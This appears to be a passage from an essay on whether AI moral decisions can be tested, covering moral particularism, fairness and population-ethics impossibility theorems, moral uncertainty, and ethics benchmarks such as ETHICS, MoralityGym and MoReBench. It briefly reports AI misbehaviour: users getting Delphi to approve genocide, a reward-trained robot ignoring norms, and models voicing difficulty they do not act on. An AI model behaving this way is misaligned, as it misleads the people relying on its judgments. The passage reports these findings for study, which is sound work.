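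To avoid the circle, people must approve the theory for reasons that they can assess themselves. They could require the system to argue in short steps, and they could look for counterexamples and compare the theory's verdicts with their own considered judgments. This last check is the most like an observation, but people's judgments may change when they read a persuasive argument, whereas the positions of the stars seen during the 1919 eclipse did not depend on what Einstein had written. Such a change sometimes corrects a moral mistake, but a clever speaker can also mislead people in this way.

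One precaution is to record people's judgments about a large set of cases before any of them sees the theory, so that the theory cannot pass merely because it changed their judgments. But this would also count against a theory that was right where most people were wrong. In a society that approved of slavery, for example, a theory that slavery is wrong would have failed.

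## Whether ethics can be stated as one consistent set of principles

The researchers who turned moral theories into formulas and programs assumed that people can write moral principles precisely enough for a computer to apply. Testers need the same precision, because they can use a theory of ethics to check a machine's choices only if the theory gives a definite, consistent verdict on each case. Some philosophers doubt that any set of principles could cover every case. Others have proved that several principles almost everyone finds compelling contradict one another.

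### Exceptions without end

In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), the philosopher John McDowell argued that no set of rules could capture what a good person knows about how to act. However carefully someone wrote the rules, he thought, "cases would inevitably turn up" in which following them mechanically would seem wrong. Suppose the hospital adopts the rule that doctors must keep their promises about beds. Then the committee learns that Ana's brother got the promise by threatening the doctor, so it adds an exception for threats. The next patient gets a promise by lying about her symptoms, so the committee adds another. McDowell would expect the committee to keep finding exceptions for ever, and a good doctor to recognise each one without having read about it.

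Jonathan Dancy defends a more radical view, moral particularism, which denies that morality depends on general principles. His main argument is that the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. The fact that it is funny is often a reason to make it, but sometimes a reason to keep quiet. Similarly, a promise to give a patient the bed usually counts in favour of doing so, but may count for nothing if the patient paid for the promise.

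This does not yet rule out principles, because a principle can mention the circumstances. "A promise counts unless the patient obtained it by threats, lies or bribery" is a principle, even though some promises don't count under it. Dancy's argument also requires that nobody could complete the list of circumstances. The evidence for that is mostly that nobody has completed it, but we would expect the same if the list were just very long.

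In one sense, a complete code must exist. Two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, so a table could list every possible case with its verdict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides agree that such a table would not count as a set of principles, because it would be full of irrelevant details and explain nothing. It would still be enough for testing, since a tester could look up each answer, but nobody could write it because it would need an entry for every possible patient.

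A principle can also be true but useless for testing. "Buy low and sell high" defines success on the stock market, but an investor can't use it to decide what to buy today. A theory that requires the hospital to produce the most well-being over all future time has the same drawback, because no tester could check whether the program had done so.

W. D. Ross took a more moderate position in 1930. He thought people could list their basic duties, such as keeping promises and helping others, but could not write a rule for weighing those duties when they conflict. The Andersons' program MedEthEx found such a rule for 18 cases of refused treatment. Small areas of ethics may therefore be codifiable even if the whole subject is not, and an engineer testing one program may need to codify only one of them.

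### Machines that learn without rules

In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used McDowell's and Dancy's ideas to argue against autonomous weapons. They reasoned that machines follow lists of instructions, so a machine could exercise moral judgment only if someone could reduce moral judgment to such a list. They thought nobody could, and concluded that no machine would exercise moral judgment, however much the technology improved.

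The claim about instructions is outdated. Nobody writes a list of moral rules to cover every case a language model will be given. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts text well, then adjusts them further to favour answers that people approve of. The model does follow instructions, but they are for multiplying and adding those numbers. It can respond sensibly to a case about a promise obtained by threats even if nobody told it about that exception.

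Purves and his co-authors also accepted that a machine without moral judgment might make fewer mistakes overall. For example, a soldier with good judgment but slow reactions might attack the wrong target 20 percent of the time, and a machine only 5 percent. They still thought it a serious objection that the machine would not act for the right reasons, but they accepted that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh it. But to calculate the 5 percent, someone must already have decided which targets were wrong.

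That decision is harder for a tester when the machine has learned from examples. If the hospital's program follows a written rule, the tester can read the rule and look for cases where it goes wrong. A learned model has no such rule, so the tester can try a thousand cases but has to guess which differences between them matter. If the particularists are right, nobody can list those differences in advance. The model might handle threats and lies correctly and then fail on a promise that a doctor made to the wrong patient by mistake.

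So particularism makes testing harder. It also undermines premise 4, that validating moral decisions requires a theory of ethics, because particularists think people can know that a choice is right without knowing any general principle that makes it right. If so, good judges could check a machine's choices one at a time. The hospital would still have to decide who the good judges are, and two doctors who disagreed about Ana and Ben could not use a rule to settle their disagreement.

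### Fairness requirements that cannot all hold

Even if people can write their principles down, the principles may conflict. A clear example comes from courts in the United States, which use programs to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that one such program, COMPAS, had labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. The company that made COMPAS replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups.

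Both sides could be right. Alexandra Chouldechova explained why in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), with a formula that holds for any program of this kind:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program labels low-risk. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the program labels high-risk.

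Suppose a program has a PPV of 0.8 (80 percent of the people it labels high-risk reoffend) and an FNR of 0.2 (it misses 20 percent of reoffenders) in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend, and the program labels 400 of them high-risk. Since those 400 are 80 percent of its high-risk labels, it must also have labelled 100 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, or 20 percent. In the second group, only 200 people reoffend. The program labels 160 of them high-risk, along with 40 of the 800 people who do not reoffend, or 5 percent. People who do not reoffend are therefore four times as likely to be labelled high-risk in the first group as in the second, although the program has the same PPV and FNR in both.

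The conflict arises only if the base rates differ and some of the high-risk labels are wrong. Both are usually true, so a court has to accept inequality on at least one measure. If the court required both error rates to be 20 percent in each group, the program would correctly label 160 people in the second group as high-risk and wrongly label another 160 as high-risk. A high-risk label would then be right half the time in that group and 80 percent of the time in the first.

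The same arithmetic would apply to a hospital program that labelled some patients as too ill to benefit from intensive care, if patients from one district arrived sicker than those from another. Testers can measure all these rates, but they cannot determine from the measurements which inequality is least unfair. Almost no real program could satisfy a theory of ethics that required equality on all three.

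### More people or happier people

Philosophers have found conflicts in population ethics that no facts could remove, unlike the conflict between fairness requirements, which better data or more equal groups could remove. Population ethics compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, as a health service must when it divides its budget between fertility treatment and care for the old. If the service ranks outcomes by total well-being, it has to accept what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller population of very happy people. For example, two trillion people with a well-being of 1 each have a total of 2,000 billion, twice the total of ten billion people at 100 each.

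Most people reject this conclusion, and it might seem that they need only find a better formula. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems that suggest otherwise. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, presents one of the simplest, which has four conditions:

- **Quality:** some population of equally happy people with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, of people whose lives are barely worth living.
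- **Dominance addition:** making everyone better off while also adding people whose lives are worth living does not make things worse.
- **Inequality aversion:** for any group of well-off people, there is some larger number of badly off people such that it would be at least as good for everyone to share a level in between, even one close to the bottom.
- **Egalitarian dominance:** if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.

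Suppose that lives at levels 1 to 3 are barely worth living and that, under the quality condition, no population of such lives is better than a million people at level 100. We first raise the million people to level 101 and add 200 million people at level 1. By dominance addition, this is no worse than before. Next, we put all 201 million people at level 2. By inequality aversion, this is at least as good as the previous step if 200 million added people are enough, and if they aren't, we can add more at the first step. Finally, we raise everyone to level 3, which is better by egalitarian dominance. The resulting huge population of people with lives barely worth living is better than the original million people with excellent lives, which contradicts the quality condition.

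Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion and so drop the quality condition. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) therefore proves a theorem with conditions that are harder to reject. It replaces the quality condition with one that excludes a worse result, the Very Repugnant Conclusion, in which a world of lives barely worth living and any number of people in torment could be better than a world of excellent lives. Simply adding up well-being implies this too, because enough people at level 1 can make up for any amount of suffering.

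Another of his conditions is that adding enough terrible lives must be at least as bad as adding any number of lives worth living. He also requires that, for a large enough group of people, having excellent lives rather than barely good ones must matter at least as much as a slight gain for one other person. Finally, a slight loss for one of the best-off people must be acceptable if it allows enough worse-off people to rise to nearly the same level. No ranking of populations satisfies these four conditions along with egalitarian dominance.

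People have disputed nearly every assumption. Knutsson objects that most of Arrhenius's theorems let gains for people who are already doing well make up for someone else's suffering, which he considers immoral. In *Repugnant conclusions*, Spears and Budolfson argue that every candidate method of ranking populations implies some version of the Repugnant Conclusion, so avoiding it is not a reason to prefer one method to another. Other philosophers think adding good lives can make things worse, or deny that a series of small steps connects an excellent life to a barely good one. *Population Ethics under Risk* points out that the usual conditions compare outcomes that are certain, so they do not apply to choices with uncertain results, which include nearly every real choice. But philosophers have proved similar theorems about uncertain choices.

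The theorems show that any theory which ranks all populations will conflict with at least one judgment that most people find compelling. Such a theory can still be consistent with itself, as is one that ranks populations by their total well-being. But if people test theories against these judgments, every theory of this kind fails at least one test, and its supporters have to explain why that judgment is mistaken.

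Population ethics hardly affects the choice between Ana and Ben, because both exist whoever gets the bed. A theory could leave it out if it covered only one ward, but not if it covered a whole health service.

### Leaving some comparisons open

Many AI systems are designed to maximize an objective function, a formula that gives each outcome a score. Because the scores put all outcomes in a single order, the theorems imply that any such function that ranks populations must violate at least one of the conditions. Eckersley therefore concluded that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have objective functions in this strict sense.

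Learning the function from people does not solve the problem, because a neural network that gives each outcome one score still ranks outcomes in a single order. The people who train it may also contradict themselves. For example, someone could approve each step from a million excellent lives to 201 million barely good ones and still prefer the first world to the last.

Eckersley would rather have the system represent uncertainty, and he describes two ways to do this. One is to let it treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to rank. He proves that in a loop like the one above, it must leave at least two comparisons open. If it settled all but one, those comparisons would together imply a ranking for the last pair, and that ranking would be the reverse of the one in the loop.

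The other way is to give each comparison a probability. Every possible ranking breaks at least one condition in the loop, so the chances of breaking each condition must add up to at least 100 percent. With four conditions, at least one has a 25 percent or greater chance of being broken, and with n conditions, at least one has a chance of 1/n or greater.

A system that cannot rank its options still has to do something. Eckersley suggests that it could wait, choose at random, look for a better option or ask a person. In intensive care, waiting leaves a bed empty while two people need it. If the system asks a doctor, the hospital has not ceded that decision, though it may have ceded all the easier ones.

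Eckersley's rule against objective functions seems too strong. A program that always gives the bed to the patient with the largest gain in survival has a fixed objective, but it never compares populations of different sizes, so the loop does not arise. Eckersley replies to a similar point that small decisions already involve the same tensions. Some do, since a hospital that weighs survival against promises has competing aims. But competing aims alone do not produce a contradiction, which requires a specific set of conditions that cannot all hold. His proposal is still useful for testing, because a theory that leaves some comparisons open can serve as a test oracle for the rest.

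### Combining several people's rankings

The hospital might give up on finding a single theory and combine the views of its committee members. With two patients, it can take a vote, but a third patient, Carla, creates a difficulty. The bed would raise the chance of survival by 30 percentage points for Ana, who is 25, by 50 for Ben, who is 80, and by 40 for Carla, who is 15. Three of the ten committee members go by promises and then order of arrival, and rank the patients Ana, Ben, Carla. Three go by the gain in survival and rank them Ben, Carla, Ana. The other four put the youngest first and rank them Carla, Ana, Ben.

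Each member's ranking is consistent, but the committee's is not. It prefers Ana to Ben by seven votes to three, Ben to Carla by six to four, and Carla to Ana by seven to three. A majority would therefore have preferred someone else, no matter who gets the bed.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. He set four conditions for any method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. The method must work whatever the individual rankings are. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how individuals rank those two. No single person may dictate the result. Arrow showed that no method can meet all four conditions.

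People most often drop the condition about pairs of options. Under the Borda rule, each member gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. Carla gets 11 points, Ana 10 and Ben 9, so Carla wins. But if Ana recovers and no longer needs the bed, Ben beats Carla by six points to four, although nobody has changed their mind about either of them. A tester checking whether Carla should rank above Ben would get a different answer depending on who else needed the bed.

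Arrow's theorem also assumes that the group knows only how people rank the options. If the members could say how strongly they preferred one patient to another, and their answers were comparable, the committee could add them up. Eckersley thinks AI systems may escape Arrow's theorem in this way.

### Acting without knowing which theory is right

Someone who is unsure whether consequentialism or deontology is correct is in a state of moral uncertainty. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) sets out how such a person should choose. This is the main reply to the view that a hospital must settle on one ethical theory before ceding decisions to a machine. The theories can contradict one another, because the person treats them as rival possibilities and does not try to believe them all.

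They start with how people handle uncertainty about facts. A doctor named Susan has a patient with one of two equally likely conditions. One drug would completely cure the first condition but kill a patient with the second, and another drug would do the reverse. A third drug would almost completely cure either. Susan should give the third drug, even though she is certain it is not the best one. Likewise, an option that no moral theory ranks first may be the sensible choice for someone who does not know which theory is right.

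Their default rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option according to a theory. For each option, the person multiplies each theory's rating by their credence in that theory (how likely they think it is to be true, from 0 to 1) and adds up the results. Suppose the hospital rates its options as follows.

| | Credence | X: give Ben the bed | Y: give Ana the bed |
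|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A (consequentialist) | 0.6 | 10 | 8 |
| Theory B (deontological) | 0.4 | −20 | 5 |

Option X scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20), or −2. Option Y scores 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5, or 6.8, so Ana gets the bed. This is the result even though the hospital thinks theory A is more likely to be true and Ben would get the bed under theory A, because breaking the promise is far worse under theory B than losing some chance of survival is under theory A.

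That last comparison depends on the units. Dividing all of theory B's ratings by ten doesn't change what it recommends, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the weather. Theory B then rates X at −2 and Y at 0.5, so option X scores 6 − 0.8, or 5.2, and option Y scores 4.8 + 0.2, or 5.0. Ben now gets the bed, although neither theory's recommendations have changed.

The method therefore needs credences and a common scale. MacAskill and colleagues do not try to say which credences people should have, but they argue that most people should be less sure of their moral views, because thoughtful people disagree about ethics and people are generally overconfident. In the research they cite, people who claimed to be 98 percent certain were wrong about 30 percent of the time.

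A hospital can compare its survival forecasts with the number of patients who live, but nobody can check moral credences that way, because a fundamental moral theory is either true or false in every case and there is nothing to count. MacAskill and colleagues suggest counting changes of mind instead, since someone who was 99 percent sure of utilitarianism and abandoned it a year later was probably overconfident. This could show that a person's credences are unstable, but not which theory deserved more credence. A survey of philosophers would only show how many of them believe each theory.

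The common scale is sometimes easy to find. Two utilitarians who disagree only about whether animals matter still agree about the value of saving a human life, and the rest of their ratings can be matched to that. Consequentialism and deontology have no obvious shared value of this kind. MacAskill and colleagues think people should choose between possible scales much as they choose between moral theories, by consulting their intuitions and more theoretical arguments. Researchers could ask the hospital's doctors how large an increase in survival would justify breaking a promise, but the answers would show only which trade-off the doctors accept, not whether it is correct.

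Where no common scale exists, the book recommends stretching or shrinking each theory's ratings until they are equally spread out, so that each theory has an "equal say" before we weight it by credence. If we measure the spread over just these two options, the theory with the higher credence always wins, so Ben gets the bed. This rule produces an answer without evidence about the scale, but it relies on a judgment about what is fair to the theories.

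Theories that treat some acts as infinitely wrong cause a further problem. If the hospital has even 1 percent credence in a theory on which breaking a promise is infinitely wrong, that theory outweighs all the others, and Ana gets the bed however much Ben stands to gain. If it also has some credence in a theory on which failing to save the patient with more to gain is infinitely wrong, the calculation gives no answer. MacAskill and colleagues point out that tiny chances of infinitely good or bad outcomes cause the same problem when people are uncertain only about facts, and they admit that nobody has found a fully satisfactory solution.

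Testers who don't know the correct numbers could still use the method by repeating the calculation with every credence and scale that reasonable people might defend, and seeing where the answer stays the same. Selling the bed to the highest bidder would probably lose every time, so a program that sold it would fail the test. The choice between Ana and Ben is harder. For Ben to get the bed, the hospital's credence in theory A must be above about 93 percent on the first scale, but only above about 56 percent on the second. At a credence of 60 percent, the hospital's choice of scale would decide who gets the bed.

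## Measuring whether a machine's decisions are ethical

Most people who test machines on moral questions use a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems, rather than calculating with credences and scales. They write moral questions, settle on the answers, put the questions to a machine and report how often it agrees. The value of the score depends mostly on where the answers came from, even though a score of 90 percent looks like the evidence a hospital would want before letting a program allocate beds.

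### Who writes the questions and the answers

In 2020, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, one of the first large moral benchmarks for language models. It has more than 130,000 items, mostly short everyday scenarios written by paid online workers. Other workers judged the scenarios, and the researchers discarded many on which the workers disagreed. A model might have to determine whether someone's behaviour was clearly wrong, or whether an excuse was reasonable, and it scores a point when its answer matches the workers' answer.

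Discarding disputed items makes the answers more trustworthy, but it also removes the questions on which the hospital most needs help, probably including the choice between Ana and Ben. Results on easy items may be a poor guide to such cases. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports that, on real dilemmas, models matched people's judgments where people largely agreed but failed to capture the range of views where people were divided. Some methods can't represent disagreement at all. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that the Andersons' program MedEthEx needed one definite answer for each training case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

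In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a model trained on about 1.7 million moral judgments. In the designers' tests, people accepted more than 90 percent of its verdicts. Members of the public soon got it to rate genocide as acceptable if it made everybody happy. Hardly anyone would put that question in a benchmark, which is partly why a good average score had not revealed the problem.

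Later researchers mostly kept the same basic method. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that most checked whether models matched human judgments on prepared scenarios. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, object that such scenarios make the task too easy by pointing out the morally important facts. In a real hospital, the promise to Ana might be one line in a nurse's notes among forty pages of blood results, and the program would have to notice that it mattered. *Discerning What Matters* adds that few tests check whether a model recognises when it needs more information.

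### Scoring a robot against a ranking

Some benchmarks test what a machine does instead of what it says. In *MoralityGym*, Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) built 98 small simulated worlds based on the trolley problem. A robot has to reach a goal while trolleys threaten people, animals or other robots. The designers choose and rank a list of norms, then score the robot from 0 to 1 by how well it follows the ranked list.

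In one scenario, a trolley is heading for five people. The robot can do nothing, pull a lever that sends the trolley towards three people instead, or push one bystander onto the track, which kills the bystander and saves the five. There are two norms, one against killing someone by pushing them and one against deaths in general. At the setting Rosen and colleagues use in their example, the higher-ranked norm gets 200 times the weight of the other. The robot's score on deaths is 1 minus the number of deaths divided by five. Its score on pushing is 0 if it pushes and 1 if it does not. Applying the formula to each action gives these scores:

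| Action | Deaths | Score if not pushing ranks first | Score if fewer deaths ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The push is almost the worst possible act on one ranking and the best available on the other. On the first ranking, a robot that lets five people die also scores nearly as well as one that pulls the lever, because not pushing is weighted so heavily that the difference between five deaths and three has very little effect on the score.

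Rosen and colleagues compared several ways of training the robot by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives numerical rewards. A program whose reward included a penalty for breaking the ranked norms performed best in every scenario, scoring between 0.79 and 0.996. The same algorithm, rewarded only for completing its task safely and quickly, scored between 0.02 and 0.52. In 12 of 14 comparisons, it did worse than a robot that chose its moves at random.

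These results are useful to engineers because they show that a program trained only to do its job may violate norms that nobody included in its reward. But they verify the program only against its specification, the designers' ranking of norms, and don't test whether that ranking is correct. Rosen and colleagues let users substitute their own ranking, and acknowledge that a strict ranking cannot represent two norms of equal force. If the promise to Ana and the larger benefit to Ben have equal force, no strict ranking can describe the hospital's problem.

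### When the answer key is wrong

Even where every item has a right answer, the answer key may give the wrong one. Suppose a benchmark has 100 yes-or-no items and a machine matches the key on 90 of them, but the key is right on only 80. On each of the 90 items where the machine and the key agree, both are right or both are wrong. On each of the other 10, one is right and the other is wrong.

If the key is wrong on all ten disputed items, its 80 correct answers are all among the 90 it shares with the machine. The machine is then right on 90 items, those 80 and the ten disputed ones. If the key is right on all ten, only 70 of the shared answers are correct, and the machine is right only on those. In general, if the key is right on *b* of the ten disputed items, the machine is right on 90 − 2*b* items.

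The machine could therefore be right on anywhere from 70 to 90 items, and its score does not narrow the range. It would be right on 74 if the key were as reliable on the ten disputed items as on the rest, and so right on eight of them, but there is no particular reason to expect this. A machine that reasons well might disagree with the key mainly where the key is wrong, while one that had learned from people like those who made the key might share most of their mistakes.

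The benchmark can also rank machines in the wrong order. A machine that was right on all 100 items would match the key on only 80, so it would rank below the machine that scored 90, which may have been right on as few as 70.

Nobody could know that the key was right on 80 items without another standard to check it against. Outside ethics, such checks are often possible. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, cite a finding that commonly used datasets contain labelling errors in 3.3 percent of cases on average. If a picture of a cat is labelled "dog", people can look at the picture again. To check a moral key, the hospital could ask a second panel of ethicists, but that panel's error rate would be unknown too.

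A model's score on a test of moral reasoning can depend heavily on the scoring criteria. MoReBench, a benchmark from 2025, tests how models analyse moral dilemmas. Human experts, described as professional philosophers, wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each case, and a language model decides which of them each answer meets. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, suspected that many criteria were too specific and broke MoReBench's own rule that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. They had two language models check all 11,450 criteria and rewrite the 44 percent that failed. When they scored the same answers again, the average for 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and the lowest new score was higher than the best old one.

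Zhu and Lazar conclude that models reason about morality much better than earlier results suggested. Their strongest evidence comes from a separate experiment in which they asked models to write criteria, as the philosophers had. The lists from three leading models covered 84 to 89 percent of what the philosophers had included.

The higher scores are harder to interpret because GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models that rewrote the key, were also graded with it, and because more general criteria are easier to meet. On the new key, a small model, Gemma 3 4B, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so either the small model is almost as good at moral analysis or the test can no longer distinguish between them. Zhu and Lazar point out that nobody has given people the same test, so it is unclear what score a competent human would get.

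### Whether an ethics benchmark is impossible

LaCroix and Luccioni think it is impossible to build a benchmark for ethics, even with better answer keys. They first object to using moral dilemmas as test questions. Philosophers designed cases like the trolley problem to expose conflicts between theories and intuitions, so these cases have no right answer, and a machine's response cannot be marked right or wrong. If the answer key comes from the Moral Machine survey, the score measures only how closely the machine agrees with the average player. A carmaker whose software scored well could still advertise it as more ethical than a competitor's.

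This is a good objection to benchmarks made of dilemmas, but a benchmark can leave dilemmas out. The hospital could test whether its program would sell the bed to the highest bidder, and whether it would give the bed to someone who had already died.

Their second argument is that designers take moral realism for granted. A benchmark needs a ground truth, meaning facts to compare the machine's answers with. In ethics these would have to be moral facts that people could know. LaCroix and Luccioni consider the reply that engineers can train a program to recognise unicorns although unicorns do not exist. They answer that pictures of unicorns do exist and that people agree on what a unicorn looks like. If there are no moral facts, however, no data can be accurate about morality, although data could still accurately record people's attitudes, conventions or preferences.

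The claim is only that designers are not entitled to assume realism, not that realism is false. This supports a weaker conclusion than impossibility. Someone who assumes a bridge is safe without checking is careless, but the bridge may still be safe.

They argue that a benchmark is impossible even if realism is true, because a machine in use will eventually encounter situations that no dataset included. They call this the long tail problem. A chess program that encounters an unfamiliar position may lose a game, but a hospital program's mistake with an unfamiliar patient may be fatal. Rare cases are also a problem for programs that read X-rays, yet people still measure how accurate those programs are. A long tail limits what anyone can infer from a score, and high stakes are a reason to demand more evidence, but neither makes measurement impossible.

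So the strong conclusion does not follow. Their arguments do show that a high score does not justify inferring that a machine is ethical.

The best reply to LaCroix and Luccioni is that a benchmark can still show that a machine is unfit for use, which takes much less philosophy. If a program sells the hospital bed, a realist would say that it got a moral fact wrong, an expressivist would condemn the sale without believing in moral facts, and someone who thinks morality is a social convention would say that the program broke one. The hospital can reject the program without deciding which of them is right. LaCroix and Luccioni could fairly answer that the test measures only what these people happen to agree on. People have agreed on terrible things, but in this case their agreement is enough reason for the hospital not to use the program.

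LaCroix and Luccioni prefer to talk about values rather than ethics. They describe value alignment as a problem of delegation, which arises when the agent doing a task has a different objective from the person who assigned it, or when one of them knows something the other does not. Since values always belong to someone, a designer who claims that a system is aligned has to say which values it follows and whose they are. The hospital might then claim that its program's choices match the priorities of 200 local residents in nine cases out of ten, rather than claim that the program chooses ethically.

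That claim is more honest and easier to test. Waters, Mapp and Honenberger (2024), in *Decisional value scores*, suggest a family of measures that would suit it. One is the share of decisions that meet a stated standard, which testers can calculate for doctors as well as programs. Waters and colleagues warn that such measures are often only rough stand-ins for what people care about.

Changing the word does not remove the moral question. The hospital must still choose the residents, and decide whether to count the views of the staff or of people who live elsewhere but may need its beds. LaCroix and Luccioni recognise that someone must decide which values are appropriate, and their proposal makes this choice visible, but it does not explain how to make it well.

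### Testing the reasoning instead of the verdict

When an answer key is unreliable, evaluators can also examine how a machine reaches its answers. In the position paper *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) distinguish the ability to predict how a given group of people would judge a question from the ability to apply a moral theory to the relevant facts and derive a verdict. They argue that existing tests concentrate on the first, and that a machine could have either ability without the other.

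Kierans and colleagues' main complaint is that researchers measure the first and report the second. Researchers often draw test questions from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of the concerns behind people's moral intuitions, such as care, fairness and loyalty. A model may score highly on care because it treats harm as important, but utilitarians, Kantians and virtue ethicists all care about harm and can still disagree about what to do. Kierans and colleagues reviewed nine representative benchmarks, including ETHICS and MoReBench, and found none with all the features they think a test of moral reasoning needs. They want ethicists to help write down what each ethical theory implies, and testers to grade a machine's reasoning separately from its verdict.

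This would make part of the answer key much more secure. People who disagree about whether consequentialism is true can often agree on what it implies, as atheists and believers can agree on what a scripture forbids. But a program that applied both theories correctly would conclude that Ben should get the bed under one and Ana under the other, so the hospital would still need to tell it which theory to use.

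Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, with Julia Haas as first author, published a different proposal in *Nature* in 2026. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of a co-author's university, the proposal separates moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them based on morally relevant considerations. A model's training data may include most published moral test questions and commentary on the answers. Testers therefore find it hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a case or reproducing patterns from that data, a difficulty Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem (*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, 2026).

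The researchers therefore ask for new questions that models cannot have seen, written so that a model cannot easily guess which answer the tester wants. They also want testers to repeat each scenario in different words and formats, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question. Testers should also change the details of a scenario to see whether the model responds only to those that matter morally. For example, it matters whether a lie to one's spouse protects a surprise party, but not which day of the week it is told. Because norms vary between cultures, the researchers suggest an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures.

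They consider evidence of competence critical before anyone relies on a model to allocate organs, which resembles premise 2 of the main argument, but they do not ask for a theory of ethics first. Their tests require someone to decide which details are morally relevant. It is easy to decide that the day of the week is irrelevant, but hard to decide whether the promise to Ana is. If the program changes its choice when testers delete the promise from her record, a deontologist would call this competence, while a consequentialist who counts only lives saved would call it a fault.

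Some researchers change only details that clearly do not matter. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) describes a test of whether a model picks out the same moral features of a case after such changes. Like the metamorphic tests of the bed program, this test needs no answer key. It also does not rely on another language model to judge the answers, which matters because nobody has yet shown that such a judge is morally competent. Models can fail such tests. Zhu and Lazar cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30 percent, even in fairly clear cases. But passing would show only that a model is consistent, and a program could consistently ignore every promise a doctor made.

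A model's account of its own reasoning may not help much either. Harvard's Ash Center describes a study in which models called tragic trade-offs difficult and then resolved them almost exactly the same way every time. In earlier research, people who were truly undecided chose roughly at random. The researchers accuse the models of "shedding crocodile tears". This may be a little harsh, since a judge can find a kind of case painful and still always decide it the same way. But the study suggests that testers should compare what a model says about a choice with the choices it makes.

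### The moral Turing test

In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral Turing test, in which a judge reads answers to moral questions from a human and a machine. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Because a machine could fail by giving noticeably better answers than the human, they suggested a comparative version, in which the judge says whose answers are more moral and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the human.

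Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued in *Against the moral Turing test* (2016) that imitation is the wrong goal. A machine could pass the test by deceiving the judge or by giving acceptable answers for poor reasons, and a machine that matched a human might behave worse than it could. They preferred to verify that a system's reasoning is transparent and reliably leads to its actions. This would give the hospital better grounds for predicting its program's behavior, but it would still have to decide how the program should behave.

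Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried both versions on 286 adults in the United States. Each participant read ten pairs of short passages explaining why some act was or was not wrong. The acts ranged from robbing a man at gunpoint to eating with one's fingers in a restaurant. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair, and the other was the best the researchers could find among 68 undergraduates' answers.

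At first the participants did not know that a computer was involved, and only seven guessed. They favoured GPT-4's passages on seven of ten qualities, including virtue, fairness and trustworthiness, and saw no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. GPT-4 passed by the standard of the comparative test, but its lead was modest. The median score across all the qualities was 1.4, on a scale where 0 would mean no overall preference and 10 would mean choosing GPT-4's passage every time.

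The researchers then revealed that a computer had written half the passages and asked participants which ones. About 80 percent were right more than half the time, so GPT-4 failed the original test. Participants most often mentioned word choice and length as clues. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the students' averaged 324. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that style also explains why people preferred GPT-4's answers.

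*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) includes a more demanding comparison than undergraduates, an expert ethicist. In the first study, people rated a GPT model's moral explanations slightly above those of ordinary participants. In the second, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from GPT-4o and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes *The Ethicist* column in *The New York Times*. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, they rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

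### What a preference for a machine's advice shows

These studies tested models that are now old, and newer ones may well do better. Even if they do, people's preference for their advice would show only that people find it convincing. That is useful to know, because people are more likely to follow advice that convinces them, but it doesn't establish that the advice is right. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus similarly told Scientific American that ethical dilemmas usually have no straightforward right answer and that ratings from a crowd may be a poor guide.

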